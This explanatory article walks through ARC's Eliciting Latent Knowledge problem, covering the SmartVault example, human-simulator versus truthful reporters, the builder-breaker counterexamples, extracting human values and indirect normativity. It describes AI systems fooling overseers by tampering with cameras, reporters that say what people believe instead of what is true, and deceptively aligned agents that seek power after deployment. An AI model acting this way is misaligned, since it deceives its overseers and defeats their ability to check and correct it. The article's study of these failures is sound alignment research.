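# Eliciting Latent Knowledge: ARC's problem and what it implies about AI and human values

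## The problem ARC posed: getting a model to report what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. The problem is how to train a machine-learning model to report its latent knowledge truthfully, even when no person can check the answer. Latent knowledge is information that the model computes internally and uses for its task, whether or not that information appears in its outputs.

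The standard statement of the problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a long technical report from December 2021. They wrote it for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose stated mission is to align future machine-learning systems with human interests. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, whose board he joined in 2026. ARC was then about a year old and consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu, according to a forum post of the time, *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*. Ajeya Cotra worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. ARC's methods have changed considerably since. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) describes a programme that uses the workings of a network to estimate how often it will fail catastrophically.

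The problem bears on human values because people apply their values to what they believe about the world. Someone who cares about her family's safety will approve a plan that she believes keeps them safe, but if the belief is false, her approval does not show that the plan serves what she cares about. A capable AI may produce plans whose consequences people cannot follow, and its internal computation may contain a fact about those consequences that would reverse their verdict if they knew it. Even a perfect understanding of what people want would not solve this as long as they judge plans by appearances.

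### The vault and the diamond

Christiano and colleagues use an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, to explain the problem. The SmartVault is a building that holds a diamond and has a vast array of sensors and actuators, the devices that act on the room. The owner can watch through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators against a sophisticated thief, so an AI operates them.

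That AI is built around a predictor, which takes in the camera's footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera would record if the vault carried those actions out. People rate how good the outcome looks in samples of predicted footage. Another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure compares many action sequences and picks the one whose predicted footage rates highest.

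No step in this loop checks whether the diamond is still there, so a plan that swaps it for a fake or feeds the camera a false picture scores as well as one that stops the thief. The owner could install more cameras and have them watch one another, which ARC thinks is a sensible but limited measure. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat all of them, and ARC also dislikes an arrangement in which people must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

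The alternative is to ask the predictor what it knows. If it correctly forecasts that the screwill still show a diamond after a thief has tampered with the camera, then something in its computation must track the tampering, unless the forecast is right only by luck. In this sense, the predictor "knows" about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define knowledge. They look for signs of it, such as an internal feature that reliably goes with the fact and helps the predictor make fewer errors, and they leave the final verdict to human judgement.

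To get at this knowledge, ARC adds a reporter, an extra part of the network that has access to the predictor's internal computation and learns to answer questions in ordinary language. If people could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get a truthful "no", they could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

### Two reporters with the same marks

The reporter needs training data, and people can only supply correct answers for situations they understand. The obvious first plan is therefore to let a weak AI operate the vault, so that anyone can spot its clumsy attempts at tampering. People label those cases and train the reporter on the labels, hoping it will also answer truthfully in cases too subtle for them to judge. ARC found this plausible at first, because the predictor has already inferred what is happening, and putting its conclusions into words seems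 like the natural thing for a reporter to learn.

To see how the plan could fail, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the human labeller each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables joined by arrows in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. They reason by computing the probabilities of the unobserved variables from the observed ones. The labeller's net might contain a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in the robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is at that point.

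One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond among the predictor's points in space, checks which of the human options its location falls under, and answers accordingly. Another, the human simulator, ignores those points and uses only the predicted footage and the actions to compute what a person would conclude from watching. When asked whether the diamond is in the room, the two reporters answer as follows.

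| Case | Predicted footage | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| Theft visible | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Theft undetectable | Diamond on pedestal | No | Yes |

The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only in the last row, which people cannot label correctly because, by definition, the theft has fooled them. Suppose the labellers mark 10,000 cases from the other two rows without a mistake. Both candidates agree with every label. Training adjusts a network to reduce its errors, and neither candidate makes any here, so the data do not favour either one.

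If the set includes one undetectable theft, a labeller will write "yes" where the truth is "no". The direct translator answers "no" and scores one error in 10,000, while the human simulator answers "yes" and still scores zero. A slip of the pen would not have this effect, since nobody could predict it from the footage. The mistake has to be systematic, one that any viewer would make. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language retelling, points out that with a wrong label in the set, the rule "tell the truth" no longer fits the data, but the rule "tell the questioner what he thinks is true" still does.

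ARC did not regard labelling errors as the main problem. If 10,000 examples were enough to train a direct translator, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable, and extreme care might achieve it. AI critics could point out how a labeller might be wrong, and researchers could discard the few examples that pull the reporter towards the human simulator. But these measures would only make the direct translator fit the training data as well as the human simulator does, so something else would have to make training favour the direct translator.

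### Builder and breaker

ARC looks for a training strategy by playing a game on paper. A "builder" proposes a strategy. A "breaker" describes a situation in which it might fail, including how the predictor works inside. The builder then says which reporter the strategy should produce in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. If the builder can show that the breaker's story is incoherent, the breaker has to find another. Otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy.

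The breaker's story may be very unlikely. It only has to be possible, and it has to end with a plainly wrong answer to a clear question, when the model's own computation contained the right one. (A theft by technology beyond human understanding still qualifies, as Cotra explained in the discussion under Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report*, because anyone can understand that the diamond has gone.)

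ARC sets this strict standard because it fears that a method that works on AI at about human level could break down soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to invent a replacement. Christiano and colleagues also think that by working on paper they can examine many strategies in the time it takes to build and test one. However, a counterexample can rule out a strategy that would work on every model anyone actually trains, and ARC concedes that its approach may completely miss strategies that exploit structure in realistic models. Each counterexample below shows only that a strategy isn't guaranteed to work, not that it would fail in practice.

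### Better labels

The original labels recorded only what a viewer would conclude, so the builder might start by having someone else do the labelling. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and labels the result herself. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. A viewer who thinks of 12, 17 and 90 finds no sign of them and concludes that all is well. The operator's label now matches the direct translator's answer but not the answer of a reporter that simulates this viewer.

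The breaker responds with a better simulator, a reporter that simulates an ideally thorough viewer who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter matches the operator's labels wherever the predictor detected the trick. It still fails when the vault's AI exploits something humans don't understand, such as a fact about transistors that lets innocent-looking memory accesses corrupt the camera's data. Operators can't deliberately include such cases in the training set.

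AI assistants might help people do science until the operator understands transistors as well as the predictor does. There are several proposals for training such assistants safely, including debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. ARC doubts these proposals but grants, for the sake of argument, that they work perfectly. Its counterexample is that science may be a much slower way to acquire the predictor's knowledge than gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its errors. Christiano and colleagues point to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more computation. ARC wants a solution that needs only slightly more computation than the unaligned system, since otherwise developers have an incentive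 to build the unaligned one. Within that limit, the assistants may not bring human understanding up to the predictor's level. A reporter that simulates the best-informed human they can produce will then pass every test but miss thefts that this human couldn't detect.

The last data strategy, imitative generalization, uses the efficiency of gradient descent. A computer searches for the change to the human picture of the world that lets people, with AI help, predict the footage best. People then adopt the improved picture and use it to label cases. The hope is that the search will add transistor physics and leave the concepts "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. In the worst case, the picture that predicts best may contain no diamonds at all, and people who adopt it will be able to forecast every pixel but not say whether anything has been stolen.

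There may be a way forward even here. Christiano and colleagues compare the situation to aliens handing us the code that runs our universe. Finding the part of the code that corresponds to a chair might be far easier than discovering the code in the first place, and the right match might seem obvious once somebody found it. But somebody still has to specify what makes a match right, and a naive search for one that gives plausible answers can lead back to the human simulator.

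This task, which ARC calls ontology identification, is to find which parts of a model's picture of the world correspond to human concepts. In the standard example of a mismatch, people think in terms of solid objects while the model represents the world as atoms. A model might also predict how a society will change using principles that don't refer to individual people. ARC worried most about messier mismatches, where neither picture is simply a higher-level or lower-level version of the other. It credited researchers at MIRI, an older AI safety institute, with recognizing the problem long before. ARC was very unsure how much of ELK's remaining difficulty came from ontology identification, and said it could be 50% or 5%. Much of the rest concerns predictors that themselves learn or plan while they run.

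### Penalties on the reporter

If no set of labels can separate the two reporters, training might still favour one of them for how it works inside. In place of the answering error alone, training would minimise a sum:

total loss = answering error + λ × penalty

Here λ is the weight on the penalty. With perfect labels, both reporters have the same answering error, so training favors the one with the lower penalty.

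Penalising complexity looks promising, because a direct translator should be simpler than a human simulator. The translator needs only a sort of dictionary from human concepts to the predictor's terms, whereas the simulator has to contain an entire model of how a person reasons about the world.

For a small predictor, the dictionary is shorter than the human model. But the human model has a fixed size, while the dictionary may grow with the predictor, and ARC sees no obvious limit to that growth. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a toy universe, the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Their predictor tracks every cell. The inhabitants see only coarse counts of live cells, and they think in terms of objects that sit still or drift across the grid. To translate "object" into cells, the dictionary must specify the whole pattern, so its length grows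 in proportion to the number of cells in the object. The inhabitants' rules for how objects behave grow more slowly. If the objects are big enough, the dictionary becomes longer than the human model, and the penalty then selects the human simulator. ARC admits that the physical versions of this story are unrealistic, but adds that the insides of existing networks already look complicated enough to make translation complex.

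Computation time is more useful to the builder, because the human simulator has to reason through a person's whole picture of the world to answer a single question, while the direct translator looks up something the predictor has already computed. This advantage also weakens when the predictor is very large. If its net has 10<sup>13</sup> variables, even a lookup may mean visiting a great many of them. But a simulator that tries to draw every inference a person could in principle draw can use almost any amount of computation. The translator reuses inferences the predictor has already made, and the computation this saves may grow as predictors do.

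So the breaker has to argue that the training questions never call for inferences that hard. Some questions are extremely hard, such as what an encrypted message says, but the predictor may be unable to answer those either, in which case the direct translator gains no advantage from them. To rescue the penalty, the builder would need a set of questions that take a lot of computation to answer by simulating a person but little to answer by reading off what happened. ARC could neither produce such a set nor rule one out. Christiano and colleagues wrote that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than the earlier ones.

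ARC was even less confident in its argument against a related idea, which is to penalise answers that are inconsistent with each other across many different inputs. Suppose an innocent-looking action helps to corrupt the camera. After that action, the predictor puts the chance of tampering at 49% and the chance that the vault really stops the thief at 1%, so it forecasts reassuring footage about half the time. A person who does not understand the action would give tampering and a real defence 1% each, and on seeing reassuring footage would think the two equally likely. The human simulator therefore reports tampering in 25% of cases and a successful defence in 25%, but almost never both, though independent events at those rates would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports 49% and 1%, without this negative correlation. A penalty could target the correlation, which is a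 by-product of human inference. The breaker replies that a bad reporter could work out which patterns look suspicious and change its answers to remove them, perhaps with little enough computation to beat the direct translator. ARC called this argument "very far from watertight".

Strategies that fail in the worst case can still be useful. Christiano and colleagues said that if they were handed a powerful AI with little time to prepare, they would train many reporters with different data and different penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter reported tampering. A faulty reporter most likely simulates a person, and a simulated person would not report a theft that nobody can see, so even a single report of tampering is credible. They expected this approach to have a fair chance of working when the mismatch between the AI's concepts and ours is straightforward, but almost certainly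 to fail for large models that carry out their own optimisation.

At the time, Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists, and a 25% chance that major progress would change ARC's whole picture of the problem within a year. His co-authors held different views. The optimism arose because ARC had first supposed that the hardest part was finding any training objective that prefers the direct translator, and several of the penalties seemed to do that in the simplest cases. By April 2022, after about nine months of work, Xu put the chance of a full worst-case solution at "maybe 1/3rd", in remarks that Astral Codex Ten quotes. He thought ARC had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had not yet run into anything like a fundamental obstruction.

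## Could we extract human values from a model that predicts people?

A solution to ELK would give people true answers about plain facts, such as where the diamond is. A more ambitious hope is to use the same methods to extract what people want, which a capable predictor may also have learned.

The hope grew out of a redundancy in value learning, an older family of proposals in which an AI learns human values and an agent then receives them as its goal. To act well among people, the agent also needs a good model of how they behave, and that model presumably covers what they care about. The system therefore holds two copies of human values, one in its goal and one in its model of the world. The copy in the world model looks much easier to get, because developers can train a model to predict by comparing its predictions with what happened. Writing down a formula flexible enough to hold human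 values and then fitting it to data is far harder.

So why not use the copy that prediction produces anyway? The plan would have three steps:

1. Elicit the predictor's knowledge of what humans really want.
2. Turn that knowledge into a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score.
3. Train an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a high score, and let the utility function supply the score.

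The plan's proposer offered it as an aspiration and did not expect it to work, mainly because "human values" is a complicated and fuzzy concept to extract from a network. The plan is still worth testing because many people find its assumptions natural: that a good predictor of people contains their values, that somebody can extract those values, and that an agent trained on them will pursue them.

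### Does a good predictor contain our values?

A model might predict people well without containing anything we could call their values. Perhaps people follow short-term rules of thumb that don't add up to a coherent set of wants. Or perhaps their values depend on details of the brain that a model doesn't need to learn to predict behaviour. Even if people do have values and their behaviour reflects them, predicting someone's choices is still different from knowing what she wants.

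Christiano described this gap well before ELK, in an essay on what he called the easy goal inference problem. Goal inference means working out what a person wants from what they say and do. He made the problem easy by assuming unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations, which is more than any real predictor will have. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He thought even this problem was wide open, because solving it still requires separating the person's choices from their mistakes.

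Suppose someone picks cake over salad at 7 of 10 lunches. She may prefer cake and choose a little erratically, or she may prefer to eat healthily and have a weak will. Researchers often assume that people choose each option with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. For cake to win 70% of the time, its pull must then exceed that of salad by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If temptation is a pull that acts on her at the counter but is no part of what she wants, the lunches tell us only that

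(value of cake − value of salad) + temptation ≈ 0.85

If temptation plays no part in her choices, she values cake more than salad by 0.85. If temptation adds 1.35 to the pull of cake, she values salad more by 0.5. Both accounts predict that she chooses cake at 7 lunches in 10, so observing a thousand more lunches would not show which one is right.

Asking her would not be enough, because her reply is also behavior, which the complete table already includes. She may say "salad" because she means it or because it sounds better, and to tell which, we need a theory of when her words reflect her wishes.

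An AI that only has to copy her can serve cake on seven days out of ten, whichever account is right. An AI that is supposed to give her what she wants should serve cake every day on one account and salad every day on the other. Christiano made this point about inverse reinforcement learning, the technique of inferring a reward from behaviour. A perfectly accurate model of a person only lets an AI imitate her. To do better than she does, the AI needs a model of her mistakes, which Christiano calls "the main affair", to determine which parts of her behaviour to disregard.

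Simple models of human error work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally. Christiano doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company. People are not just rational agents with added noise, and he saw no reason to think that fully describing their imperfections would be easier than fully describing their behaviour. If someone did find a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, his best guess was something like reproductive success, which is not the answer people were looking for. He expected ordinary AI progress to bring good prediction of human behaviour anyway, and he was interested in the part of the problem that this would leave unsolved.

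### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists who face two theories that fit the data equally well usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether this would work here. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and bias. A pair fits the person's behaviour π if

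*p*(*R*) = π

Without further assumptions, every reward function *R* fits, because one can choose a planner that ignores *R* and outputs π. Caution doesn't help an AI in this position, because whatever it does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann then measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. By this measure, three absurd explanations are among the simplest.

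| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and outputs her behaviour | Zero for everything | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she least wants |

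Each of these takes only a few more lines of code than a program for her behaviour. No pair can be much shorter than that program, because running its planner on its reward function produces her behaviour.

Reversing both the planner and the reward function in the sensible explanation gives another explanation that predicts the same behaviour. The reversed planner works against whatever reward it is given, so the two reversals cancel out. The second explanation is about as complex as the first, but an AI that adopted its reward function would work directly against the person.

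Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, but this part is a conjecture. Their evidence is that a full account of human bias needs a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include the size of this effect for each person and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

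A good objection to the conjecture is that the same trick works on physics. "Start with nothing, and then let everything happen exactly as it did" is a short recipe given a description of everything that happened, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of nature. If people really do act by wanting things and planning for them, the sensible explanation may be the shortest program for their behaviour, and the absurd ones slightly longer. This seems right, but it does little to rule out the evil twin, which is longer only by the few symbols needed to write the reversals, and that margin depends on the programming language. It is also doubtful that people have a single reward function that drives what they do.

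These results concern behaviour, so they don't prove that a trained network lacks our values. A network might represent people's wants separately from their mistakes because that is a convenient way to predict what people do. But training favours accurate predictions, and the two accounts of the lunches predict equally well, so training doesn't guarantee that the network will contain the right one.

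Armstrong and Mindermann saw "no reason for despair". People judge each other's wishes and lapses and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few simple ones would let an AI infer the rest from data. For the lunches, one might be enough, such as the assumption that what a person endorses on calm reflection counts for more than what she grabs at the counter. A good predictor of people could presumably also predict which choices they would call mistakes. However, such judgements differ between cultures, and one person's view of her own values can shift with the order of the questions. Somebody still has to decide which judgements count, however accurate the predictor is.

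### Can anyone get the values out?

Even if the predictor contains a good account of what people want, a reporter trained on human answers may be a human simulator. If we asked it what we want, it would output what we would say we want.

The problem is arguably worse here than in the vault example, where a penalty on complexity had some chance of working against the human simulator. A network trained to predict people already contains the model of a person that a simulator needs. Christiano raised this difficulty in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his June 2022 reply to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He wrote that even if people make no errors in the training set, an AI that understands the world can quickly repurpose its model of a human to predict human judgements. It will then copy human errors in situations unlike those in training.

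Answers about what people want are also harder to check than answers about the diamond. Everyone agrees on what it would mean for the diamond to be gone. But if the reporter's answer is that the woman at lunch really wants cake, although she says she wants salad, people who knew every fact about her lunches could still disagree about whether that answer is right.

ARC kept such questions out of ELK. It aimed at narrow elicitation, which means getting honest answers only to questions that people already understand and that have unambiguous right answers. Christiano and colleagues listed the complexity and incoherence of human values among the problems they were not engaging with. They also discussed a person who believes that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and who questions an AI that knows about viruses. The person's idea of miasma is too vague to give most questions about it a definite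 answer, and they thought philosophy, not machine learning, should work out what the AI should reply. "What do humans really want?" may also lack a definite answer, unlike the question of whether a diamond is still in its vault.

Even true answers about what people want now would not amount to a utility function, which has to score every outcome, including futures nobody has thought about. Christiano and colleagues give the example of whether an alien form of life has moral value. People may lack the concepts to answer that, and there is no obvious reason why a model that predicts today's people would have developed them. ARC's own approach to defining an AI's goal uses the model only for plain facts and leaves value judgements to people.

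### Will the agent pursue the goal?

A perfect utility function would solve outer alignment, the problem of finding a training signal we would be happy for an AI to maximise. It would not solve inner alignment, which requires that the trained AI actually pursue what the signal rewards, including in situations unlike those it was trained on.

An experiment with the video game CoinRun shows the difference. Researchers trained an agent with a reward of 10 points for getting a coin and nothing otherwise. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still headed for the end. The reward function was correct for the new levels too, but the agent had learned a different aim that earned the same points in training.

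An agent trained on extracted values could still have this problem. The values come from a model of the world, so the reward should stay correct as long as that model keeps predicting people well in new situations. But a correct reward does not guarantee a correct policy, the rule by which the trained agent chooses its actions. Developers could fix many errors of the CoinRun kind by continuing to train the agent after they deploy it. This would not help against an agent that behaves well until it can take over, because the reward function would have nothing to penalise before then.

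Christiano and colleagues acknowledged this gap in their own plan for a training signal. They wrote that even if developers carried out the plan perfectly, its last step might produce a deceptively aligned agent, which earns its reward in training but seeks power once deployed. They believed the techniques needed for ELK would probably apply here too, because training would again have to produce an honest model, this time an agent, rather than a dishonest one that scores equally well. They also suggested using imitative generalization to learn what the agent knows without training the agent itself.

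This hope is reasonable, but only the resemblance supports it, and ARC had not found a penalty that reliably selects honest reporters in the worst case. ARC thought that a worst-case solution to ELK could be part of a plan that fully solves outer alignment, but would probably only help "put a significant dent" in inner alignment.

Six months later, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano sounded more doubtful about the training signal as well. He wrote that there is probably no physically implemented reward function that we would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to maximise as hard as possible. He was most optimistic about reward functions that get smarter as the agent does, whereas the extraction plan fixes a utility function before training the agent. He also agreed with Yudkowsky that rewarding an AI does not in general make it want the reward. Beyond some level of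 ability, AIs with many different motives would all do well in training, because doing well preserves their influence.

Alex Turner objects to splitting the problem into an outer and an inner half. As CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023) summarises his argument, the usual strategy is to capture what we want very precisely in a loss function, train the AI on it, and get the AI to care about nothing else. Turner holds that each step introduces either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. If he is right, the extraction plan is harder than it needs to be, because it requires both a near-perfect formula and an agent devoted to that formula alone.

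Christiano continued to treat a bad training signal and a deceptive agent as separate dangers. On 11 December 2022 he discussed supervision in writing with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, another alignment organisation. In the transcript, *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*, he gives a simple story of how supervision might succeed. People evaluate a random sample of an AI's decisions with the help of AI assistants. If they do this well enough, any action that the AI knows we would dislike on reflection will predictably get a low reward, and training will select an AI that tries to act well.

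He named two main ways this could fail. The evaluations may not be good enough, or the AI may be deceptively aligned, earning high rewards only to serve long-term objectives that it pursues once conditions differ from training. The assistants are meant to improve the evaluations and don't directly address deception. ELK also belongs mainly with the evaluations, since Christiano described his work as about AI supervisors that don't use what the planning AI implicitly understands.

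Alfour worried that a planner might learn to plan years ahead when its supervisors had proved reliable only for day-long plans. Christiano answered that whatever let the planner do this should also help the supervisor, which he pictured as an extra part of the same model with access to the same data. That is a fair reply about the quality of evaluations, but it doesn't address deception. He trusted experiments to deal with that, and thought it more likely than not that, if the problem arises at all, researchers will be able to study it in the lab in advance.

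### Knowing what people want and trying to do it

Christiano had already separated knowledge from motive in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, an April 2018 essay. He calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. An assistant might buy apples for his employer because he thinks she likes them, when she prefers oranges. He has made a mistake, but he is aligned, because he was trying to get her what she wanted. If he knew everything about her, he would make fewer mistakes, but he would not be more aligned.

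Christiano gave the same definition, under the name intent alignment, in an interview with Daniel Filan in December 2021, the month of the ELK report. The definition also shaped his 10% risk estimate. He explained in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* that the estimate covered only cases in which people try to build an AI that does what they want and the AI "wasn't even trying" to.

By this definition, a predictor that has worked out human values has knowledge that an aligned AI could use, but that knowledge does not make any AI aligned. Christiano also thought the knowledge was easier to get than alignment. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he wrote that training produces a good model of the world more robustly than it produces a disposition such as "trying to help humans". He thought that even an AI that imitates examples of someone trying to be nice would be more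 likely to end up imitating the physical process behind the examples than to pick up a general habit of niceness.

Christiano thought alignment research still had to address the question of what people want. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* he called the phrase "what H wants", where H is the AI's operator, even more problematic than "trying". Making it clear enough to guide an AI's behaviour was part of the alignment problem as he defined it. But an aligned AI could start work without a complete account of human values. If it did not know whether its operator preferred apples or oranges, it would decide whether to ask her by considering how much the choice mattered to her, how sure it was of its guess and how annoying the question would be.

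## From factual answers to a goal for an AI

An AI that compares thousands of plans needs some way to rank them. ARC proposes asking the model only for plain facts, rather than the more obvious question of how good each plan's consequences would be.

Christiano and colleagues left out the question of how good a plan is because it falls far outside narrow elicitation. Judging the very distant future would also depend on facts the model couldn't explain in terms we have now.

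### Which questions count as plain

Narrow elicitation covers only questions that people already understand and that have a clear right answer. When ARC offered prizes for solutions to ELK, it called such questions "straightforward" and added the condition that the model knows the answer. The model doesn't have to teach people new concepts or mention events they have no way of asking about.

ARC mainly wants to find out why things look the way they do. Suppose the cameras show people living normal, healthy lives. The natural explanation is that the AI met people's needs, they went on living, and working cameras recorded it. But the same footage could come from a camera pointed at a film, from automata built to resemble people, or from actors trained to look happy. A film can show almost anything, so it would show ordinary life only if somebody had deliberately made it look that way. Christiano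 and colleagues want a reporter that can distinguish the natural explanation from these alternatives. The reporter doesn't have to describe the alternatives correctly. Even "it just happened by chance" would be acceptable, because people would then know that the natural explanation was false.

This test can work even when an AI describes a room as constantly changing physical fields instead of solid objects. Suppose someone swaps a woman's chair for an identical-looking one at 7:05, and at 7:06 she asks whether it is the one she was sitting on before. It would plainly be wrong to tell her that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it, when it looks the same because someone picked a good copy. If someone had instead replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time during that minute, people could argue about whether it was still the same chair, but saying that nothing had happened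 to it would be just as wrong.

Now suppose that someone asks an AI to make a strawberry from scratch. There may be no clear answer to whether the result is a strawberry, because nobody has settled which arrangements of atoms count. ARC's approach doesn't need an answer, because the person can ask where the result came from instead. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant, which grew from the seed of an earlier plant, and so on back to a plant that was alive before the AI did anything drastic. Nobody doubts that this was a strawberry plant. A strawberry made from scratch has no such history, so someone who wants a real one can insist on an ordinary origin without defining "strawberry".

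Narrow elicitation should expose a tiny machine in Bob's brain that impersonates him, but it can miss one that only nudges him. Suppose Alice asks Bob to pick a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines have altered the electrical field in one of his neurons. People have no explanation for such a choice except randomness, so ARC accepts "randomness" as an answer, even though it leaves out the machines. If Alice asks for the capital of France and Bob says "Paris", people would explain that he knows the answer and is inclined to give it. If a machine has replaced the part of his brain responsible and produces the answer for him, a reporter that says Bob answered "Paris" because he learned it in school is unambiguously wrong.

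### Why plain answers might be enough

Christiano and colleagues saw a good chance that narrow elicitation would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. They compared a good future to the diamond in the vault. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves.

ARC also expected few borderline cases in a world that is going well. It should be obvious that people are alive, healthy and happy, and if this has become debatable, something has already gone wrong. The AI can avoid such a future without settling the debate. This argument works best if people change slowly. If people chose to rebuild their bodies and minds, "alive" and "healthy" might become ambiguous even though nobody had harmed them.

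### A chain of people to trust

ARC proposed turning factual answers into a goal for an AI through a form of indirect normativity, which means defining the goal by a procedure and letting people's later judgements determine its content. Suppose an AI is deciding tonight whether to lock a woman's door. The procedure has four steps.

1. She judges only the next 24 hours. The AI predicts what each action would lead to, and she asks it plain questions about the predictions. She learns that she will have eaten by tomorrow if it locks the door, and will have missed a meal if it doesn't.
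2. From all the people in the futures the AI is considering, she picks the one she most trusts to decide next. This will usually be a version of herself from the near future, and here she picks the one who has eaten. She could choose somebody else, for example if she expected to die or thought another person would decide more wisely.
3. That person picks the next one in the same way, and so on. These people don't exist yet, so the AI predicts whom each of them would pick.
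4. After a great many rounds, the AI predicts how much the last person would like each action it could take tonight, and takes the one that person likes best.

If H<sub>0</sub> is the woman today, the rule is

H<sub>n+1</sub> = the person H<sub>n</sub> most trusts to decide

action tonight = the action that H<sub>limit</sub> likes best

where H<sub>limit</sub> is the last person in the chain. Nobody has to wait for the chain to play out, because all of it happens in the AI's predictions. The woman can't say what should happen in a thousand years, but she can say whether tomorrow looks all right. The last person in the chain has had time to work out what matters in the long run.

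Christiano and colleagues offered this as a rough illustration and did not claim it was fully precise or even necessarily desirable. The real world isn't deterministic, so each person would choose a probability distribution over successors, and the procedure would need a way to combine the successors' opinions. People would also want help choosing. For example, two AI systems might debate which successor deserves more trust and support their claims with the model's answers to plain questions.

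Christiano had proposed another form of indirect normativity in 2012. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's announcement, Wei Dai, a longtime participant in alignment discussions, asked how the two versions differed. Christiano replied that the older version defined the goal as the output of a computer program that would take an extremely long time to run, and that even an AI able to acquire power might be unable to reason about something so abstract. The newer version relies on easier predictions about people in the real world and on predictions about the future that any power-seeking AI would have to make anyway. Dai pointed out that the chain might still lead to people in very improbable worlds, about whom the AI could say little. Christiano answered that the people in the chain should closely resemble people who will actually exist.

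A long chain also has many points at which it can go wrong. At one day per link, 30 years takes about 11,000 links. If each link had a 1 in 10,000 chance of sending the process irreversibly off course, only about a third of chains would stay on course. Christiano and colleagues accept this kind of risk as essentially inevitable, because people already shape who they will be tomorrow by what they do today, with or without AI. That defence is fair for the ordinary errors of human life, but weaker if an AI's own actions introduce new ones.

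### What the chain takes for granted

The proposal needs several assumptions unrelated to honest reporting. It assumes that people are fairly easy to keep safe and reasonably happy while their AI carries out complex plans to gain influence and keep options open for them. It also assumes that people are content for AI systems to provide the basics and otherwise mostly wait until future people have worked out what is good. Christiano calls these two assumptions "strategy stealing". The idea is that whatever strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain lasting influence, people's own AI could use a similar one for them.

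The AI and the people in the chain must also be able to reason about the situation at least as well as the report does. The AI only has to keep people safe, gather resources useful for many purposes, and hand over control of them later, so it doesn't need to predict the opinions of distant people in detail. It can work out that future people will be unhappy to be powerless, even if it doesn't know what they would have done with the power.

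Christiano and colleagues argue that a long chain of people is not too strange for an AI to reason about, because an unaligned AI faces a similar problem. It has to gather resources for future copies of itself, which will gather more for later copies. An aligned AI would also have to understand what people mean by "safe" and how they want to develop. They expect good outcomes if the aligned AI is as smart as its unaligned rivals, reasonably competent at reasoning about people, and honest about the futures it predicts.

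ELK would help only with honesty. An AI that protects people has to use some of its resources to feed and defend them, while a rival that doesn't care about people can use everything for growth. If this disadvantage turned out to be large, the plan could fail even with a perfect reporter.

### How ARC would use the answers

A reader who had worked on ELK wrote in a review under ARC's announcement that many people were confused about how it fitted into a broader alignment plan. Christiano had explained in a forum comment that ARC hoped to train AI systems on how much people like the actions the systems propose. If the overseers knew everything the model knew, this would be ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings serve as the reward. When the model understands something the overseers don't, ELK would give them the key facts they need to rate its proposals.

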